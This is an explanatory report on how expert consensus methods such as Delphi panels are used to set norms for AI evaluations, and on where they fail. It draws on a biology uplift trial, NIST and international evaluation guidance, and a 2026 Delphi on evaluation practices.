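# Consensus methods for setting AI evaluation norms, and how they fail

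## AI evaluation norms and why experts are asked to set them

Consensus methods are formal procedures for reaching one group judgment among experts who begin with different views. Medicine and environmental assessment have long used them when a decision cannot wait for conclusive data. People who test AI systems now face similar decisions about what to test, how to test it and what to do about the result. Their measurements so far are not enough to settle these questions.

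An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or what harm could follow from its use. A common kind is the benchmark, which has a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule. The evaluator gives the model the questions and counts its correct answers. Other evaluations involve people, such as human uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who attempt a task with AI help and people who attempt it without. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this help as an intervention whose effect the researchers measure, much as in a drug trial. An evaluation norm is a shared rule about how to test AI systems, how to report results, or what result should trigger action.

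*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an uplift study, serves as an example throughout this report. The researchers tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, which could be put to dangerous use. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped lab on five tasks that together model that procedure. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only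 group (6.6%) completed them.

### Five kinds of norm

Hong and colleagues had to make many decisions before they could count anyone, and a reader who wants to act on their percentages has to make more. These decisions call for five kinds of norm.

One kind of norm fixes the construct, the ability, tendency or risk that the evaluation is supposed to measure. The construct could be the model's knowledge of virology, its skill at coaching a beginner, or the risk that a malicious beginner ends up with a pathogen. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. Even the word "uplift" refers to different constructs in different organisations. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI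 institute uses it for what bad actors could do with AI in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but when it does, it means the change in performance from one model version to the next. Choosing a construct depends partly on facts, such as which step stops a would-be attacker, and partly on a decision about which harms are worth measuring.

Norms of method rest mainly on facts, because evidence can show that one choice gives a more biased or noisier answer than another. One such choice is the comparison group. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends considering marginal risk, meaning what the AI adds to what a web search already provides. Hong and colleagues' internet-only group allows that comparison. They also had to decide who counts as a novice (81% of their participants were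 undergraduates) and whether to leave the models' safety classifiers on (they had them off). But some technical choices also involve value judgments, such as the cutoff for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 0.025, which meets the conventional cutoff of 0.05 but not the cutoff of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues want for new causal claims. A stricter cutoff means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and statistics can't settle how to trade one against the other.

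Norms about what evaluators must publish also affect what readers believe. Someone who read only the main outcome of the trial would conclude that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues also reported that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and that a statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated the success rate with AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate without it. The 95% credible interval, the range in which that model places the true value with 95% probability, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. What to publish is mostly a factual question about what others need to check the work, except where the details could help an attacker or let a developer train a model on the test questions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the prompts and hiding the rest, which is a compromise between allowing checks and preventing these harms, and cannot be derived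 from data.

Action thresholds depend even more on value judgments. Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards once AI help raised a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.5. Hong and colleagues' best estimate, a factor of 1.42, is just below that threshold, but the top of their interval is far above it. Whether the best estimate or the upper end should trigger the promise depends on how bad it is to hold back a harmless model and how bad it is to release a dangerous one. Vague wording makes thresholds even harder to apply. Kelly and colleagues point out that many existing thresholds refer to increases in human capability without specifying whether the human baseline already includes AI.

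The last kind of norm sets how much weight each risk gets. An eight-week laboratory trial takes money and staff that could have gone to tests of cyberattack skills or biased answers. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, is the US government's point of contact with AI companies on testing. Its remit names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also includes harmful bias among the things to evaluate. Facts about likelihood and severity bear on the ranking, but two people who agreed on all of them could still rank the risks differently, and no experiment would show that either was mistaken.

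Evaluators rely on expert judgment for factual questions because most of the data that would answer them does not exist yet. In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST observes that some evaluation results get "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting" and that there are few guidelines for building rigorous benchmarks. Finding out which tests predict real-world outcomes could take years of trials like this one, and evaluators have to choose a test now. The case for asking experts about values is weaker. A virologist knows better than a layperson which laboratory step beginners fail at, but does not necessarily know better how much risk the public should bear.

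### Validity, reliability and agreement

Validity is the degree to which an evaluation supports the conclusions that people draw from it. Kelly and colleagues divide it, following a standard scheme from the social sciences, into four parts, each of which comes down to a question one can put to the virus trial:

- Construct validity: do the tasks capture the ability of interest, or a narrow stand-in that is easy to score?
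- Internal validity: did access to AI cause the difference between the groups, or did something else? (If the internet-only group had used chatbots on the quiet, the comparison would have suffered. Four of the 76 reported occasional use, and leaving them out changed no conclusion.)
- External validity: does the result carry over to other people, settings and models?
- Statistical conclusion validity: are the numbers strong enough for the claim? With nine successes in all, they are strong enough for very little.

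A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. A reliable benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Agreement is the extent to which the experts on the panel give the same answer, so it describes the panel and is not direct evidence about the test.

A panel can agree completely, use a reliable test, and still be wrong. Suppose a hypothetical panel of twelve biosecurity experts in spring 2025 has to judge whether a model that beats specialists on written biology questions will make beginners much more likely to complete the laboratory work. Persuaded by impressive benchmarks and reasoning that sounds right, all twelve vote yes, which is consensus under any voting rule. A few months later, a trial by Hong and colleagues finds that 5.2% of beginners complete the work with the models and 6.6% without them, even though the researchers had picked models with strong scores on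 relevant biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues conclude from this gap between benchmark and laboratory results that assessments of biological risk need testing in the physical world.

A panel that now agreed unanimously that AI gives beginners no help with such work would be going beyond the evidence, just as the earlier panel did when it agreed unanimously that AI does help. The interval around the main result includes AI-assisted success rates from a quarter of the internet-only rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

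A survey can record opinions that diverge from experience, as the participants' own views show. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet-only group became more confident that an AI model would have helped them, though they had not tried one. Over the same period, people who had the models came to think the models had helped them less.

People can expose a panel's mistakes by checking its judgments against a criterion, an outcome they can know independently of the panel. For factual claims about a method, a criterion is at least possible, even if obtaining it may require eight weeks and a laboratory. There is no criterion for how much weight to give one risk against another. A panel that ranks biological risk above cyberattack may be unrepresentative, or careless about the facts behind its ranking, but no later measurement will prove the ranking false. A norm tracks validity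 if following it makes the conclusions drawn from evaluations correct more often, and only a criterion can show that it does.

### Setting norms without a formal method, 2024 to 2026

The organisations that wrote the first norms for AI evaluation mostly relied on interviews, meetings and open calls for comment. The Frontier Model Forum based its 2024 brief on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms, adding outside views "where possible". It acknowledged that there was "little scientific consensus" on how best to evaluate particular safety concerns. Its advice is sensible and general. Evaluators should involve specialists in the risk at hand, test whole systems as well as the models inside them, vary the wording of prompts because small changes can greatly affect scores, and test both ordinary use and deliberate attack. The Forum did not publish how many people it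 interviewed or how many had to share a practice for it to be included, so readers cannot tell whether every firm follows a practice or only two firms like it. All the firms also have a stake in how others judge their models.

On 30 January 2026, NIST's centre for AI testing, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of preliminary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, and gave the public 60 days to respond. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft reflects the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading US AI organisations, as well as measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. CAISI asked, among other things, which practices were established and which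 were only emerging, and when benchmarks are less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

These are the questions one would put to an expert panel, but anyone could answer by email, in any form, on whichever points they liked. Civil rights and civil society groups praised the effort in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see it strengthened and expanded. Public comment is more open than a closed round of interviews and can turn up mistakes that the drafters missed. But it is a poor way to measure agreement, because commenters select themselves and do not all answer the same questions. CAISI also had no plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders would have trouble seeing which objections changed the text. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of updates for the centre does not include a final version.

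The third effort, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, joins government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. People from industry and technical organisations also attended. Two months later the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, which the UK's AI Security Institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

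Nearly everything the members agreed on concerns method and reporting. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start and match the test settings to it, depending on whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance. They should also check the quality of their results, try to make them robust and generalisable, and consider other languages and cultures. Reports should let others repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and put the main findings in words a policymaker can follow. None of the eight areas covers what result should trigger action, or how much one risk should count against another. The members also left open whether evaluations should use risk models, which are accounts of how the measured characteristic could lead to real harm. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be.

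The published account does not report a vote, a consensus threshold or a count of dissenters, so it is unclear how the members established that they agreed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the outcome a "preliminary consensus" and adds that it reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including AI 800-2. The other members may have examined the American practices and found them good, or the host's work may have set the terms of the discussion. Neither announcement gives evidence for choosing between these explanations, and a record of what each member thought before the meeting would have helped a lot.

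The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build, and is much more specific than the February list. It recommends that evaluators write down a precise definition of the construct and of what it leaves out. If they use one AI model to grade another's answers, they should check a sample of the grades against human judgment. They should adjust their prompts on one part of the test questions, typically 70 to 80%, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, a split that a footnote calls a rule of thumb. The document also warns that the decision to automate grading pushes evaluators toward constructs that a machine can score easily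 and away from the ones they care about, which is a problem for validity.

The document openly limits its scope to existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, assessments that need specialist judges, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, open-world evaluations (an emerging type) and human uplift studies. The virus trial would therefore fall outside its scope, as would the question of how to interpret a result of 5.2% against 6.6%. For uplift studies, the Network refers readers to preliminary suggestions from RAND.

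Some of the gaps are closing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists follow-up papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on three of the five open questions: how to test whole systems, what information to share, and what to put first when resources are short. It lists none on risk models or report templates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift itself, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for superintelligence), open for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027. Norms for trials like Hong and colleagues' are therefore still being negotiated, again through public comment.

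*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred full-time employees are dedicated to AI safety evaluation, in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. Because the field is so small, the experts who draft a norm, comment on it and later work under it will often be colleagues, and colleagues in a friendly meeting can easily leave doubts unspoken.

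### Three formal methods

Formal consensus methods give every expert the same questions and a chance to answer them privately. In a Delphi panel, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In the nominal group technique, experts in a structured meeting write down ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them and vote privately. In structured expert judgment, organisers ask experts for probability estimates for uncertain quantities and often give more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) mentioned that a Delphi on consensus standards for AI evaluation was already in progress.

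## How a Delphi panel works and how accurate it is

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better estimates from groups of experts. An earlier RAND project had combined the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which anyone could check against the results within a day. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds, with feedback between rounds. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

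The early method had three features, and *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives a reason for each. Anonymous questionnaires keep forceful people from dominating. Controlled feedback, the summary that organisers return between rounds, cuts out talk that serves somebody's interests without helping to solve the problem. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer in order of size), so every opinion counts and nobody has to give way. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a four-questionnaire procedure in which organisers still invited experts whose answers fell outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) to defend or reconsider them. The early method needed no consensus threshold, because a median exists however much the experts disagree.

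Companies took up the method to forecast technology, and by 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned. Some studies asked about goals rather than facts. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes organisations using Delphi to list their objectives and divide 100 points among them, and educational planners using it to set goals for colleges and universities. Delphi is now widely used in medicine. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) examined 287 studies that sought consensus on a health topic, from a collection of 7,044 Delphi studies published between 2016 and April 2021. Those panels produced treatment recommendations, definitions and curricula, among other things.

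This change of purpose made a panel's accuracy harder to check, because people can score an estimate once the answer is known. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reviewed the predictions from a 1969 Delphi forecast with its contributors and found them over-optimistic. The result of the virus trial would likewise have shown how far off a panel's forecast was. If the panel had instead recommended that every uplift study include an internet-only group, there would be no later outcome to score the recommendation against. Researchers could check it only by running many studies with and without such a group, and the panel could publish its guideline without waiting for those studies.

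### The steps of a guideline Delphi

Suppose a government institute asks a Delphi panel to agree on guidance for running uplift studies. The work has eight steps, and the organisers make decisions without the panel at nearly all of them.

1. The institute appoints a steering group, which settles the question, the budget and the schedule. There is no panel yet to object.
2. The steering group writes the item list, meaning the statements that panellists will rate. One might read "Uplift studies should include a comparison group with internet access but no AI." In the classical procedure, as Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe it, the experts raise the issues themselves in an open first round, but most organisers now skip this. Boulkedid, Abdoul and colleagues (2011), in *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, reviewed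 80 studies and found a median of 59 items on the first questionnaire. Only 31 of the 70 studies with information on the point let experts add to the list. A norm that nobody put on the list can't win agreement.
3. The steering group chooses the panel. It alone decides which professions count as expert, whom to invite and how many, and different panels can reach different results. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 people whose knowledge differs. The health panels that Schifano and Niederberger examined had a median of 31 members in the first round and ranged from 4 to 1,014.
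4. Panellists rate every item privately, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 9, and may add comments. The organisers alone choose the wording, the scale, the order of the items and whether to offer a "don't know" option. Even order matters: in one experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, the sequence of topics affected the ratings of both patients and professionals.
5. The organisers send out controlled feedback. A panellist might learn that the median for the comparison-group item was 4, that their own rating was 2, and that two people thought an internet-only group unrealistic now that search engines give AI answers. The organisers decide whether to include reasons at all, and they select and condense the comments. In 62% of the health studies, the published report did not explain how they had analysed the open answers.
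6. Panellists rate again, and may keep their earlier answers. The organisers decide which items come back and whether to reword them.
7. The organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when enough items have reached consensus, or when answers no longer change much. Rowe and Wright prefer stable answers as the test and suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough. (Accuracy peaked at the third round in one experiment they cite and at the fourth in another.) If experts have good grounds for differing, they add, it would be a mistake to hold more rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus.
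8. The steering group turns the surviving items into a guideline. A small edit at this stage, such as changing "should consider" to "should", gives readers a norm that nobody rated.

A careful steering group can make these decisions well, but readers can rarely check whether it did. Boulkedid and colleagues reviewed 80 studies, only one of which printed its questionnaires. Of the 69 that published a list of indicators, 23 gave the ones on the first questionnaire. Readers also learn little from the name of the method. Researchers called their Delphi "modified" in 43% of the health studies, but some counted a face-to-face meeting as the modification and others counted the absence of one.

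### Consensus thresholds

A guideline needs a rule for which items to include. Schifano and Niederberger found that 81% of the 287 health studies they reviewed used some form of percentage agreement. The cut-off was usually 70, 75 or 80%, but it ranged from 40% to 100%. Researchers also differ over which ratings count as agreement. In 45% of the studies they combined neighbouring points on the scale, such as 4 and 5, in 14% they counted a single point, and in 12% they didn't make clear which points they had counted. Some researchers use the median or a measure of spread, alone or with a percentage.

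Suppose 100 people rate an item on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Forty-five choose 5, forty choose 4, ten choose 3 and five choose 1. The 50th and 51st ratings, counted from the lowest, are both 4, so the median is 4.

| Rule for consensus | What the ratings show | Does the item pass? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% rate it 4 or 5 | 85% do | Yes |
| At least 90% rate it 4 or 5 | 85% do | No |
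| At least 75% rate it 5 | 45% do | No |
| The median is 4 or higher | The median is 4 | Yes |
| At least 90% are within one point of the median, and over 60% are on it | 95% are within one point, but only 40% are on it | No |

The last rule is stricter than the 80% rule, and it measures how tightly the ratings cluster, wherever on the scale that happens, rather than support for the item. Suppose that 21 of the people who chose 5 lower their rating to 4. The item now passes, because 61% of the ratings are at the median and 95% are within one point of it, even though the average rating has fallen from 4.2 to 3.99. Neither rule considers why five people chose 1. If those five are the only panellists who have run an uplift study, their reasons may matter more than the other 95 ratings.

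Several of these rules are defensible, so organisers who choose one after seeing the ratings can choose whichever gives the result they want. They should therefore publish the rule before the first round. Yet 18 of the 80 studies in Boulkedid and colleagues' review never described how they had defined consensus. Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 of 490 candidate studies because the reports left it unclear how the researchers had determined consensus, or whether they had run a Delphi at all. The 287 studies they kept are thus the better-documented part of the literature.

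The response format also matters. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of 3-, 5- and 9-point scales in which a 75% cut-off gave the least consensus on the 5-point scale and the most on the 9-point scale, though the number of points that counted as agreement also varied. *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey* (Del Grande and Kaczorowski, 2023) compared scoring items one at a time with putting them in order. The researchers recruited 20 patients and 16 clinicians in Quebec to set priorities for organising heart care in family practices. An open first round produced 41 items. The researchers then randomly assigned 18 people to rate the items from 1 to 7 and 18 to rank them within thematic lists. Each group went through two more rounds, with feedback only from its own members, and 30 of the 36 people finished.

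Both groups put the same six items at the top, in slightly different order. But each group's seventh priority was missing from the other group's final list, and only 11 of the 16 items on each list appeared on both. The two groups ordered those 11 items fairly similarly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). That score overstates how well the full lists agree, because it leaves out every item that only one group kept. People found ranking harder than rating, and in the second round only 7 of 15 people in the ranking group gave reasons for their answers, compared with 14 of 18 in the rating group, so the ranking group had less to learn from each other.

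The trial had no second rating group, so it can't show how much of the mismatch came from the format and how much from ordinary variation between two panels of 18. Either way, the top six items seem safe to include in a guideline, but two of the top ten would have been different.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Dalkey's team set out in 1968 to test whether Delphi makes a group more accurate as well as more united. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate quantities listed in almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers, but the researchers did and could check every estimate. After the first round, the students saw the group's median and the limits of its interquartile range, then estimated again. Over 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, stayed the same on 80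 and became less accurate on 51. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, which is better than chance, but more than a third of the changes made it worse.

Part of the gain arose because students who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed, and those who changed mostly moved toward the rest of the group. This pulled the average toward the answers of the better-informed. But the answers converged much faster than they improved. A student's distance from the median had a much stronger effect on how much they changed their answer than their distance from the truth. For a given spread of answers, the average error was also larger in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. The organisers of a guideline Delphi have no true answers to compare with, so they would see the convergence but could not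 tell whether it was too much.

It is less clear that the feedback caused the improvement. In one of Dalkey's experiments, students answered 20 questions and reconsidered them a day later without seeing anyone else's answers; nine medians improved and nine got worse. With feedback, eight improved and five got worse. These differences are small. Rowe and Wright cite two later experiments in which feedback worked no better, or worked worse, than simply asking people again.

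The content of the feedback may explain some of this. Dalkey found no benefit from adding reasons to the statistics, but in Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, panellists who saw reasons without averages improved the most. They were less likely to change their forecasts than people who saw averages or nothing, but when they did change, they tended to move toward the right answer. If this holds for guideline panels, the summaries sent to panellists should include reasons, not only medians and percentages.

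Dalkey also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, half by each method. The anonymous median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7, though Dalkey acknowledged that this split could easily be chance. In a second experiment, students who had already received feedback then discussed the questions in small groups, and nine medians improved while eight got worse. Dalkey thought the experiments as a whole counted against discussion, but I think these numbers are close to even and favor Delphi only slightly.

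Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, compared Delphi with "statistical groups", in which researchers average the estimates of people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties (their 2001 chapter gives one tie). Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods. The 2001 chapter lists six comparisons with the nominal group technique, of which two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

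These tallies count a small study with a narrow margin the same as a large one with a wide margin. The experiments also differ a lot from one another and from real panels, since most used students and gave them only statistical feedback. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, warns that the few validation studies often leave out the conditions of the test, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure help. A 1971 experiment suggests that accuracy depends on how well panelists know the subject. Staff of a computing company and naval personnel answered almanac questions in separate panels, and their accuracy rose over the rounds on questions from their own field but fell on other questions. Over three rounds, a panel of machine learning researchers could therefore become more accurate about benchmark design and less accurate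 about what beginners find difficult in a virology lab.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

RAND, which invented the Delphi method, also published a critique of it, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He considered Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique in principle and probably in practice", and argued that institutions should stop using it until experiments showed otherwise.

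Sackman's most basic complaint was that Delphi organisers reported opinions about the future but rarely compared them with events. He also thought the consensus was "specious". He argued that showing panellists the median in effect tells them the right answer, and that anyone who holds out faces another tedious round. He likened the result to laboratory experiments on conformity. He also found the questions vague and the answers hasty. When he timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire, he finished in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds an item.

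Sackman also considered the comparisons with face-to-face groups unfair. Dalkey had chosen discussion leaders at random. In an often-cited dissertation from 1966, Campbell had asked graduate students to forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups did better on 13 and worse on 2, but the face-to-face groups had no leader and had to follow a fixed timetable. Sackman pointed to another study, on estimating a complex software task, in which the face-to-face group did substantially better.

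Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, although he accepted that Delphi was open to many other criticisms and needed more research. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975. Another commentator, Twiss, held that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be rejected entirely because RAND had published them, which is a weak reason to credit them. After reviewing the evidence, OBrien concluded in 1978 that the method's validity was still unestablished after 25 years of use.

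Dalkey's data are evidence against part of the charge about conformity. If panellists had only moved toward the median and never past it, the median would have stayed where it was. It moved on 140 of the 220 questions, usually toward the truth, so at least some of the students were drawing on their own knowledge. The 1999 tallies also contradict Sackman's blanket verdict, at least for estimates, though he had said himself that the unreliability of most Delphi results was suggested and not proven. But he was right that convergence is poor evidence of accuracy, and Dalkey's finding of excess convergence supports him. His complaint about missing criteria applies even more to guideline panels than to the forecasters he was criticising, who could at least have checked their forecasts against what happened.

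Dalkey had already considered how to test Delphi on value judgments, for which he saw no agreed meaning of accuracy. He proposed three indirect signs that a group was estimating something real: its answers do not scatter evenly or split into two camps, they converge after feedback, and a similar group reaches similar judgments. A prejudice shared by all the panellists would produce all three signs. Convergence is the least informative, since his students readily converged on wrong numbers. Agreement between separate panels is more informative, but organisers have to pay for a second panel. Dalkey also mentioned some evidence that people asked how they personally feel about a question hardly converge after feedback. If a panel quickly agrees on how much risk the public should bear, its members may therefore be treating the question as one of fact and the median as the answer.

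## Delphi panels on how AI should be evaluated

The Evals-Consensus project, also called AI Evaluation Consensus, used a Delphi panel to agree on good practice for testing AI systems. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, introduced it as a preregistered protocol (the organisers had put their plan on record in advance) and encouraged readers to nominate themselves as participants. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the project had published its guidance after the Delphi and a public consultation. Individuals and organisations from around the world signed an accompanying statement of support.

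According to the organisers' summary, 121 people took part over two rounds, in four groups: academics and civil society; AI labs and industry; auditors and other third-party evaluators; and AI safety institutes and regulators. They judged 32 candidate practices, which the organisers had divided into 109 specific sub-items. The panel reached consensus on 27 of the practices (84%) but only 73 of the sub-items (67%), so it agreed more readily on what evaluators should do in general than on how they should do it. A person can, for example, support quantifying uncertainty but object to a particular way of doing it. Evaluators need these details to follow the guidance, but the panel did not agree on a third of them.

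### Where the 32 practices came from

The organisers drew their item list from a systematic review of published literature, which *Evaluation Cards* describes. Some people worked on both the paper and the Delphi. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces David Manheim, one of the paper's many authors, as the project's head of methodology.

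The reviewers looked for papers that recommend how to evaluate or audit AI systems. They searched two databases on 1 June 2025, added results from the AI search tool Elicit, and took suggestions from experts until the end of that year.

| Where the reviewers found papers | Papers found | Left after a check of titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a preprint server (titles only) | 612 | 42 |
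| Google Scholar (top 50 results) | 50 | 15 |
| Elicit | 50 | 10 |
| Suggestions from experts | 27 | 27 |
| References in papers already under review | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 748 | 103 |

All 36 papers from experts or reference lists passed this check, compared with 67 of the 712 from searches. The experts were people and organisations already writing evaluation standards. Consulting them is a sensible way to find important work that a title search misses, but, as the reviewers acknowledge, it also favours the views of people who are already influential.

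They then read the 103 papers in full and removed 48, mostly because the papers were too narrow or had appeared before 2020. Removing three duplicates left 52. Half came from the United States, judging by the corresponding author's address. Thirty-eight addressed developers, and only one addressed users of AI systems.

The reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, warnings and requirements from these papers. Two people independently sorted each one by type, stage of the evaluation and purpose, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.2 wrote the first draft of the codebook for this sorting, which a human author then corrected and substantially edited. The two sorters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.865 and 0.895 for the categories that allowed only one label (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The codebook states that sorting an item does not mean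 endorsing it.

Reporting and transparency came up in 320 of the 730 recommendations (44%), while 39 (5%) concerned monitoring after release and 15 (2%) concerned the tools and technical set-up for running a test. The reviewers infer that the field sees its weaknesses as failures of disclosure more than of practice. Alternatively, disclosure may be the easiest thing to recommend in a paper that has to cover every kind of evaluation.

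The reviewers turned 730 fragments into a questionnaire by starting from seven published frameworks that set out the stages of an evaluation. They merged these into 11 categories, asked experts for comments, and reduced the 11 to five stages: design, preparation, execution, later use, and reporting. At least three of the seven frameworks have an author who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, so some of the same people wrote the source material and shaped the questions, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

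Two of the 52 papers, TRIPOD+AI and REFORMS, are themselves the results of earlier consensus exercises. TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, and REFORMS is a set of recommendations for science that uses machine learning. If the 2026 panel endorsed a practice that came from either one, that would not be fully independent confirmation, because the earlier experts' agreement had helped to put the practice on the list.

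The largest gap is tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The reviewers left these tests out because methods for them were only starting to develop, but expect most of their recommendations to apply to agents anyway. That seems likely for recommendations like recording which model version was tested, and less likely for deciding when two runs in a changing environment are comparable. By June 2026, the AI Evaluation Digest described the year's main challenge as organising costly and complex agent evaluations so that they can be reused.

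### What the practices require of an evaluator

*Evaluation Cards* prints a version of the list from before the panel finished, so the final wording may differ. Twelve of the 32 practices concern design, eight concern preparation, three execution, three later use, and six reporting. About two thirds require evaluators only to explain, document or supply something. The rest require other work, such as checking whether test questions had leaked into the model's training data.

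The virus trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates how the list would work. Under the design practices, the researchers would define what they were measuring and explain how success in their laboratory relates to the real-world risk. Under the execution practices, they would describe how the tested model differed from the one the public uses, including that they had the safety classifiers switched off.

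One sub-item would have researchers justify the sample size and state the smallest effect they could expect to detect. Suppose the researchers had known that 6.6% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks. With about 76 people in each group and the usual 5% significance cutoff, a standard approximate formula gives them an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raises the success rate to about 22%. They would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. A reader who knew this in advance would be much less tempted to take "no significant difference" as reassurance.

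Other practices leave the hard choice to the evaluator. Under one sub-item, evaluators state which results would trigger which actions. A developer could comply by promising new safeguards if AI makes beginners 1.5 times as successful, or only if it makes them ten times as successful. The panel could therefore agree on this practice without agreeing on any threshold for action.

Even on matters of method, the list often asks evaluators to disclose a choice without settling which choice is better, as with keeping test questions secret. The AI Evaluation Digest describes an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks, which found that half were saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the best models well, and that private test sets gave no robust protection against this. The newsletter later described a game-theoretic paper that favours random, private benchmarks because developers who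 can't see the questions have to improve their models broadly. The findings are compatible, since one concerns saturation and the other developers' incentives, but the first weakens the case for secrecy and the second strengthens it. The Delphi list asks the evaluator to report what is secret and discuss the trade-off with reproducibility, which both supporters and opponents of secrecy can vote for.

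This makes consensus easier to reach but less informative. It is still worth having, because readers can discount a benchmark score only if they know that the questions were public.

### Broad and strong consensus

The organisers scored each group separately. In their summary, consensus is "broad" if support is at least 50% in every group, and "strong" if it is above 70% in two or more groups. The labels sound like steps on one scale, but as stated they measure different things. These hypothetical scores show how they come apart:

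| Support in the four groups (%) | Average of the groups (%) | Broad? | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72, 71, 35, 30 | 52 | No | Yes |
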